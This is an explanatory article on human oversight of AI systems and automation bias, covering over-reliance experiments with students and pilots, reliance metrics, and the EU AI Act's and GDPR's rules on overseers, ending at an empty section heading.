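# Human oversight of AI when overseers know about automation bias but do not act on it

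## What overseers do and how automation bias is measured

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer checks an automated system's output and can reject or change it, because the system will sometimes be wrong. Hospitals rely on such oversight for software that reads scans, and employers for software that ranks job applicants. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, can weaken this check. Psychologists studied the bias in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before today's AI, and lawmakers have since taken it up. Most prominently, the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of it. Whether awareness changes what overseers do is a separate, empirical question.

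### The overseer's job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. In one example, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the scan with those marks in view and can override the tool. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy also count as overseers. Research on automation bias mostly concerns people in the first radiologist's position, who must decide whether to accept a single output.

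*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Teaching overseers about automation bias adds to their knowledge, but it gives them no extra authority or time and may do little for their self-control.

### Commission, omission and complacency

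Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on an automated output that is wrong, such as by letting a spellchecker change a correctly spelled surname into an ordinary word. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as by sending a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

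*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both in a setting where mistakes matter more. The researchers asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case contained one prescribing error. The system either correctly alerted students to the error, gave no alerts, or missed the error and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. The researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check against a drug reference, which they could easily open in the software.

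With no alerts, the students missed the genuine error in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the system failed to flag the error, they missed it in 78% of cases, so they did considerably worse with a faulty aid than with none. They also left out the safe medicine in 64% of cases with a false alarm, compared with 7% of cases without alerts. The students had been explicitly told to verify and had the means to do so, but they still made both kinds of error. The study can't show how much the instruction helped, because every student received it.

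Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Someone who spot-checks one in a hundred outputs may be behaving sensibly if the system almost never fails, but would be complacent if it failed one time in twenty.

People can be complacent about automation even when they know the risk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. He wrote in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". This is a single anecdote, but McNeill was probably better placed than almost anyone to know the system's limits.

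### Attention and the monitor's task

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Because attention is limited, people tend to give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so checking seems less and less worthwhile, and the person is attending to something else when the system finally makes an error.

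Automation bias fits this account too. A person given a recommendation may simply stop gathering other evidence, which is close to complacency. But some people look at the evidence and still follow the wrong recommendation. Lyell and colleagues describe this as "looking but not seeing", meaning that people look at the contrary information without processing it. If that is right, warnings may not help much, because they change what people believe, and people can believe they should attend to something and still fail to do so. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that training does not easily remove either.

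Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation, though, because an overseer with a light workload can still over-rely. The medical students had only prescribing to do, and neither interrupting them nor lengthening the cases from six pieces of information to seventeen made a significant difference to their errors.

Part of the problem is the job itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including monitoring the automation. People do this badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log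 does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge saw a worse underlying problem. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than a human can, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The skills needed to judge the result and to take over also fade without use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites some recent evidence of this from medicine, a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI.

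The argument applies only partly to a radiologist or a caseworker. The half-hour limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas these overseers make decisions about a steady stream of cases. They may also know things the system does not, such as how the patient looked on arrival, and in those cases the task is far from impossible. But errors are rare in their work too, and an overseer who accepts two hundred correct outputs in a row is being trained not to check.

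### From knowing to overriding

For awareness of automation bias to stop a wrong output, the overseer must know of the bias, check the case at hand, notice the error, and override the output. Overseers can fail at any of these steps.

Overseers may lack the relevant knowledge, or what they know may be too general to use. Knowing that people over-rely on automation doesn't help an overseer tell which of today's outputs is wrong. Knowing how a particular system tends to fail is more practical, and Gaube and colleagues list understanding error modes among the skills that overseers increasingly need.

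Verification means looking at the evidence behind an output before accepting it. This takes time, and overseers who know they should do it may still skip it because the queue is long or the system has been right all morning. Employers can make this worse, and Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly. Sometimes the overseer would have to assemble the evidence from several systems, or there is no evidence available and even a conscientious overseer cannot check the output.

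An overseer can check thoroughly and still miss an error. They may look at the relevant information without registering it, as some participants in the human-factors experiments did. Or they may register it but misread it, because they are inexperienced or because the system's answer has already influenced their interpretation. More checking will not fix this, since a trainee who spends twice as long on every scan is still inexperienced at reading them.

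Overriding is the step most easily overlooked in discussions of awareness. An overseer may be fairly sure that an output is wrong but let it stand because they lack the authority to override it or don't want to be blamed if the machine was right. Effort also matters. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

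Records of accepted errors don't show which step failed, so researchers need other data, such as whether the overseer opened the evidence or what the overseer would have answered without the system. Identifying the failed step matters because a warning, though a sensible remedy for forgetting to check, is useless to an overseer who lacks permission to disagree.

### Three fractions and a worked example

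Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that they reject. The override rate is the share of all outputs they reject, whether correct or wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer corrects 20 (40%) of the wrong outputs and lets the other 30 through. The overseer also changes 19 (2%) of the 950 correct outputs, making them wrong.

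| Measure | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Under-reliance | right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 19 ÷ 950 = 2% |
| Override rate | all outputs rejected or changed ÷ all outputs | 39 ÷ 1,000 = 3.9% |

The overseer reviewed 1,000 cases and agreed with the system on 96.1% of them. This left 30 missed errors and 19 new ones, for a total of 49, compared with 50 if there had been no overseer.

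To halve the errors to 25, the overseer would have to catch 44 of the 50 wrong outputs, because the 19 wrongly changed outputs leave room for only six misses. That is a catch rate of 88%, more than double the original. An overseer who never changed a right output to a wrong one would still need to catch half of the wrong outputs.

An overseer reduces the number of errors only if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and F is the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. If p is 5%, H must be more than 19 times F, so an overseer who wrongly changes 2% of right outputs adds more errors than they remove if they correct less than 38% of wrong ones. The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, an overseer who corrects all 10 but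 wrongly changes 2% of the rest leaves about 20 errors, twice as many as the system made alone.

An override rate alone is weak evidence of how well overseers catch errors. In the example, the rate would be 3.9% whether all 39 overrides fell on wrong outputs, leaving 11 errors, or on right ones, leaving 89. Organisations may be tempted to use override rates because they can read them directly from their logs. Over-reliance is harder to measure because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. Bengio and colleagues mention one proposal, the "reliance drill", which periodically tests whether staff rely too heavily on the AI.

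The example also shows what better checking alone could achieve. Suppose the overseer made the 20 corrections after checking 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and noticing the error in 25. If a warning led the overseer to check all 50, and they noticed and overrode errors at the same rates as before, they would correct about 25, and 44 errors would remain. Anyone who expects awareness training to make oversight reliable is assuming that overseers already reliably notice and override errors in the outputs they check.

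### More suspicion or better judgement

A warning can also make an overseer more suspicious without making the overseer any better at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to distinguish wrong outputs from right ones:

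d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is 1.80. The criterion is the amount of doubt a person requires before stepping in.

Suppose a warning leaves d′ at 1.80 and lowers the criterion until the overseer catches 60% of the wrong outputs. On the standard form of the model, the share of right outputs wrongly changed then rises to about 6%, or 58 outputs. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 40%, so an evaluation that measured only over-reliance would count this as a success, even though total errors rise from 49 to 78. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says that a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". The change may still be worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a needless change to a right output. Here a miss would have to be about four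 times as bad, because the overseer catches ten more errors but spoils 39 more right outputs, and someone ought to judge deliberately whether it is.

### Reading the published figures

Many studies of appropriate reliance don't report both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Like the override rate, these last two measures don't account for whether the advice was correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly argues that research on language models needs to consider good and bad advice separately when studying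 appropriate reliance.

A person who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without the system, as the medical students did in nearly half the cases without alerts. To account for this, researchers either use a control group that works without the aid or ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used the before-and-after design, which lets researchers count the cases in which someone switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. These switches are much stronger evidence of the system's influence than agreement alone.

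The drawback is that studies use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%. The first figure is a share of the cases where the humans were initially right, and the second is a share of the cases where the AI could have helped, so neither is comparable with the 60% and 2% in the example above. Averages can also mislead. In the same study, over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed with one another on a wrong answer. Terms vary between studies too. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the "hit rate" is the share of correct advice that people accept after initially disagreeing with it, whereas in research on error-checking a hit is an error caught.

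Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, often crowd workers with no stake in the outcome, and seven used a simulated AI. Their results are therefore only suggestive of how overseers would behave in a hospital or a benefits office.

With those reservations, it is reasonably well established that in some contexts people over-rely on AI outputs and discount contradictory information. Bengio and colleagues reach this conclusion and report that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the effect appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Bengio and colleagues list teaching people to use AI competently as one remedy, but caution that its usefulness varies a great deal between settings.

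## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to keep overseers aware

The EU's AI Act of 2024 names automation bias in its rules on human oversight. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and it mentions no other. The rules cover high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU product-safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and asylum. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The oversight rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no regulator or court has enforced them yet.

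### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the CT tool that looks for bleeding, the provider would be a software company and the deployer a hospital. Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

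- **(a)** understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance. The radiologist might need to know that the tool often misses small bleeds.
- **(b)** remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, particularly when the system informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes.
- **(c)** interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing what a 70% probability of haemorrhage means.
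- **(d)** decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **(e)** interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts safely.

Point (b) concerns a state of mind. A radiologist who knows that people over-rely on AI tools, but accepts a wrong output without looking at the scan, has still remained aware as the point requires. Points (d) and (e) concern powers, which are easier to inspect because an official can test the override function and the stop button. But an overseer who has the power to reject outputs may never use it.

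The five points help overseers know about automation bias, notice errors and override wrong outputs. None of them requires anyone to verify a particular output before accepting it.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires verification, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Records can show whether two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully they looked.

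The overseer in the earlier worked example accepted 60% of wrong outputs and rejected 2% of correct ones. If two such overseers checked each match independently and either could block it, only 36% of wrong outputs would get through, but the share of correct outputs rejected would rise to about 4%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both people see the same two photographs and tend to make the same mistakes. The gain could disappear if each assumes that the other is checking properly.

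EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exception may matter as much as the rule.

### What deployers owe

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. Under Article 26(2), they must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requires much more than awareness. An overseer whose manager forbids overrides lacks authority, even if the software allows them. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check, but the Act does not say so. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so a hospital still largely decides how many scans its radiologists read in an hour.

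Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep the logs it generates for at least six months. Depending on what the system records, these logs could help an investigator see how overseers worked.

Article 4, on AI literacy, sets a more general duty. It has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Originally, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not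 suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its *AI literacy* guidance that Article 4 requires neither a standardised course nor a certificate. It recommends that organisations keep records of what they do, since a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. An employer could apparently comply by running a sensible general course on AI, even if nobody who took it changed how they checked outputs.

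### Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism

Laux and Ruschemeier begin with a mismatch between the AI Act's text and the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the article on providers' duties, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Psychologists attribute it to many things, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and the design of the interface. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest.

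Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, but Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training, does not. One proposal is to read the two articles together, so that the competence and training required by Article 26(2) include awareness of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it. A deployer could argue that lawmakers chose to name the bias only in Article 14.

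They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as merely a duty to notify, and will just add a paragraph to the manual. They think this is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never finds out whether its measures work cannot claim that it is. On this reading, evidence that overseers relied too heavily on the system could count as evidence that the provider failed in its duty, and that failure can lead to a substantial fine.

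Somebody would then have to prove that the bias had occurred, and one case of an overseer accepting the system's error proves little. Psychologists usually establish a bias by studying many decisions in an experiment, and recreating a workplace for one would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert testimony is the only realistic method for now. A psychologist could look at what the deployer told its overseers and check the timestamps for decisions that took only seconds. This evidence is useful but ambiguous, because a quick decision may be reasonable in an easy case.

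Proof is harder still where nobody knows the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a system that selects candidates for interview. The provider states that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The overseer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so reasonable people could disagree about whether there was anything to correct. Without proof that the output was wrong, nobody can establish that the overseer should have rejected it.

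How serious this is depends on the work. With a CT scan, later scans or surgery will often settle whether the patient was bleeding. Even in hiring, an employer could run the kind of reliance drill that Bengio and colleagues describe by planting indisputable errors in some outputs, such as marking a candidate down for lacking a degree that is plainly on their CV. The drill would show whether overseers catch blatant mistakes, but it would reveal much less about whether they catch subtle unfairness, which is harder to define and probably the greater worry.

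European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards, which are technical specifications to help providers comply. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on human-AI interaction more broadly. This could take the form of a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists had verified. Testing every oversight arrangement empirically might be the "gold standard", but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would want to impose the cost. They would have liked a clause in Article 14 itself but thought an amendment unlikely. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but left Article 14 unchanged.

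A reference to research would make it harder for a provider to rely on a warning that experiments had shown to be useless. But its effect would be limited, because most experiments on appropriate reliance have used novices. A provider could find some support for many measures, but very few would have good evidence from real workplaces.

Some systems may not be covered by these duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude from its own assessment that an Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a system can influence people even if its provider didn't intend it to. If the provider overlooks this, Article 14 does not apply, including its duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. The provider must document its assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it,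 but nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

### The case for the law as written

Awareness is one duty among several. The provider must also make effective oversight possible, explain the system's limits and give overseers the power to reject its outputs, and the deployer must assign oversight to trained people with authority. A provider whose software made overrides nearly impossible could not defend itself by pointing to a warning on the screen. On this reading, the awareness duty in point (b) is a minimum that is easy to meet, and it would be odd to leave it out, since overseers are unlikely to be better off not knowing about automation bias.

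The division of labour also makes some sense. A hospital sets its own staffing levels but cannot write the software's instructions or design its screens. The software company can make those instructions clear and design a screen that doesn't encourage people to click "accept".

A stricter duty to reduce automation bias might even do harm, because providers could comply by making overseers suspicious of everything. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise this danger even under the existing wording, since a provider might display doubts about its own outputs to encourage overseers to correct too much. If the law set a target for over-reliance alone, providers could meet it through such overcorrection even when total errors rise, as in the earlier worked example.

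Another possible rationale, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, is that lawmakers would rather tolerate some human error than let machines make the decisions. They add that the science is still unsettled, which may explain the weak wording. A single article of the Act has to work for radiologists, recruiters and asylum officers, and a loose requirement may last longer than a prescribed technique.

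This is a good defence of including point (b), but it relies on the other duties being enforced. "Effectively" and "necessary support" are vague terms, and regulators may be tempted to inspect the warning in the manual because it is the easiest thing to find. A warning alone would be a weak safeguard, because in an experiment with recruiters, a warning made them check more but not choose correctly more often.

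### Whether a human really made the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. An organisation can avoid the prohibition by having a person decide, so the protection depends heavily on how much that person must do. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the exact requirements unclear.

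The Court of Justice addressed part of the question in 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use when deciding on loans. The Court considered the whole process of granting a loan, including the score that came before the lender's decision. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the judgment, the final decision counts as automated if the score decisively determined it, even if a person at the bank had real power to decide otherwise.

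This is a different test from the one in the AI Act. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns what determined the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply fully with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2), with staff who know all about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. (They doubt that SCHUFA's own scoring system counts as AI under the Act.)

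The SCHUFA test, though, has the same weakness as an override rate when used to measure over-reliance. Two loan officers might each follow the score in 98% of cases, one after examining every file and finding the score usually sound, the other without opening any. Their logs might look much the same, so a court would need further evidence to tell the officers apart. The test also does not depend on whether the score was correct.

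The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a real human contribution in more detail in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which expressly offers no legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. It lists four conditions for effective oversight, and shares three of them with *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, namely the means to intervene, adequate information and intentions that fit the role. The fourth is agency, meaning that overseers can actually override a decision when appropriate, whereas *Design Considerations* lists self-control.

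Awareness of automation bias is not one of the conditions, though it could form part of the information condition. Article 14 of the AI Act covers the means to override in points (d) and (e) and information in points (a) and (c). The deployer's duty in Article 26(2) to give overseers authority covers agency, at least partly. Neither provision clearly covers intentions.

In two of the EDPS's examples, oversight failed mainly because overseers lacked agency or the right intentions, not because they were unaware of automation bias. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals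 in human resources and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers enough time to review decisions and ensure that they can override the system without fearing the consequences. It also advises deployers to treat a system as though it were operating autonomously if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This sound advice is more demanding than anything the AI Act says explicitly about working conditions.

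### The position in late 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether standards were available. The Council and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, so the duties will take effect even if the standards are late again.

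| Provision | Who must act | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the development of staff's AI literacy | February 2025; current wording since July 2026 |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Providers of high-risk systems | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
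| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Providers of high-risk systems | Enable overseers to disregard, override or stop the system | Same dates |
| Article 14(5) | Providers and deployers of remote biometric identification | Ensure that two people separately verify each match | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Same dates as Article 14(4) |

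Many systems will fall outside these duties for longer. Under rules the European Union adopted in July 2026, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt indefinitely, and its provider could keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

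Official guidance does not yet cover Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification, and that guidance on compliance will follow. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, but sets no deadline.

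The Commission does not appear to have published any guidance on what a provider must do to meet point (b). Harmonised standards could specify this, but they were still delayed in July 2026, and it is unclear what they will include about automation bias. For now, providers have to decide for themselves whether a sentence in the manual is enough.

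## Pilots and plant operators: being told about the bias versus experiencing failures

A sentence in a manual is probably the weakest way to make overseers aware of automation bias. In the late 1990s, psychologists tested a stronger method. They taught people about the bias just before a simulated flight and then counted their errors. About ten years later, researchers in Berlin compared people who had only been told that an automated aid could fail with people who had also seen it fail. The aids were programs with planned faults and were far simpler than today's AI. But the researchers knew exactly which outputs were wrong, which is rarely true in a real workplace.

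### An aid that students distrusted but followed

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the flight simulator that the psychologists used. Students steered with a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events and displayed how to respond. The researchers told the students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Checking the aid took only a glance at another part of the screen.

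In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had the aid and half did not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

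These students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Students who believed that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Greater suspicion might have helped them, or they might have become more suspicious because they checked the gauges and caught more of the aid's mistakes.

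### A lesson on automation bias

The second experiment tested awareness training on 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They told the third group to verify every instruction and also explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and taught them how to prevent both. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

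| What the researchers told the group | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| They could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must verify, plus a lesson on automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The third group made about a third fewer commission errors than the first, and Skitka reports that it did significantly better than each of the other two groups. The comparison with the second group matters more because it isolates the effect of adding knowledge of the bias to an order to verify, but the evidence for that effect looks weak. Each group had 32 crews, counting a solo flier as a crew. Given the variation within the groups, the difference of 0.72 errors between the second and third groups is only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference of 1.25 errors between the first and third groups is about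 three standard errors. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the lesson and the order together work better than mere permission to verify, but much less evidence that they work better than the order alone.

The lesson had no significant effect on omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. A likely reason is that nothing on the screen reminded students to check for these events, as a wrong instruction could, so they had to keep watching the gauges while steering. Students had been told in the lesson to do this, but it is hard to remember for a whole flight.

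The on-screen prompt was unlikely to reduce omission errors because it appeared only with instructions. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member reduced commission errors. The co-pilots could not monitor the flight full-time because they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Each partner may also have left the monitoring to the other. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches avoids part of this problem by requiring the two people to verify separately.

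*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the experiment, also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One published summary of the research reverses these results, probably by mistake, because the NASA report gives the group averages for commission errors and reports no effect on omissions.

The NASA report doesn't give the number of correct instructions that students rejected, so we can't rule out that the lesson increased under-reliance. This is less of a worry than in most oversight work, because students could check any instruction against the gauge, which was always right. A radiologist who doubts a correct output has no infallible reference to check it against.

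### Professional crews

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues ran a companion study with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, published in 2001 as *Aircrews and automation bias*. The bias persisted despite training and on-screen prompts. The best predictors of a crew's performance were how it did on an ordinary comparison flight and how important the event was. The study used only two-person crews, so it could not show whether a second pilot helped.

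Several things could explain why the lesson seemed to help students but not pilots. The pilots had presumably spent years learning to cross-check their instruments, so a short lesson would have told them little new. The students had no such habits and more room to improve. It is also hard to recruit enough professional crews for an experiment, and a small study can easily miss a moderate benefit, so the training may have helped the pilots even though the effect wasn't significant.

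A third, more troubling possibility is that some pilots remember evidence they never saw. The simulated flights included a false warning of an engine fire, and some pilots later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the instruments had never shown. Mosier and Skitka's group found these "phantom memories" first in solo pilots and then in crews. A pilot who sincerely remembers checking the evidence has no reason to think a lesson about failing to check applies to them.

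### Accountability

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how students in the flight simulator were affected by being accountable, meaning that they expected to have to justify their performance to somebody else. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), making students responsible for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias, but making them responsible for steering or responding quickly did not. This makes sense, because a student who has to answer for speed has a good reason to follow the aid without checking. Productivity targets could likewise make overseers accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

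Results were less encouraging in a 1998 experiment with pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation bias*. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because it added little to the responsibility that professional pilots already feel. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers had not assigned this feeling at random, so conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. In Kupfer and colleagues' own hiring experiment, reminding people of their responsibility did not increase checking.

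### Why reviews of these experiments disagree

Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about whether awareness training works. Parasuraman and Manzey state in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Lyell and colleagues write that attempts to counter it "have had little success". Kupfer and colleagues, however, cite bias training as effective because students who received it did better than those in the other groups.

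One reason is that Lyell and colleagues cite the 2001 study of professional crews for both training and prompts, while Kupfer and colleagues cite the student experiment. Another is that preventing a bias is a much higher standard than reducing it. Cutting over-reliance from 64% to 43% is an improvement, but an organisation that counts on its overseers to stop errors would still let through more than four in ten.

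Neither reason explains the disagreement about accountability, on which both groups cite the same student experiment. Lyell and colleagues list accountability among the measures that had little success, while Kupfer and colleagues list it as a success. Kupfer and colleagues seem closer to the experiment's result, at least for students. Lyell and colleagues also count exposure to automation failures among the disappointing measures, which seems too harsh because the Berlin experiments found that exposure had some large effects, though only on particular kinds of error.

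### Letting operators see the aid fail

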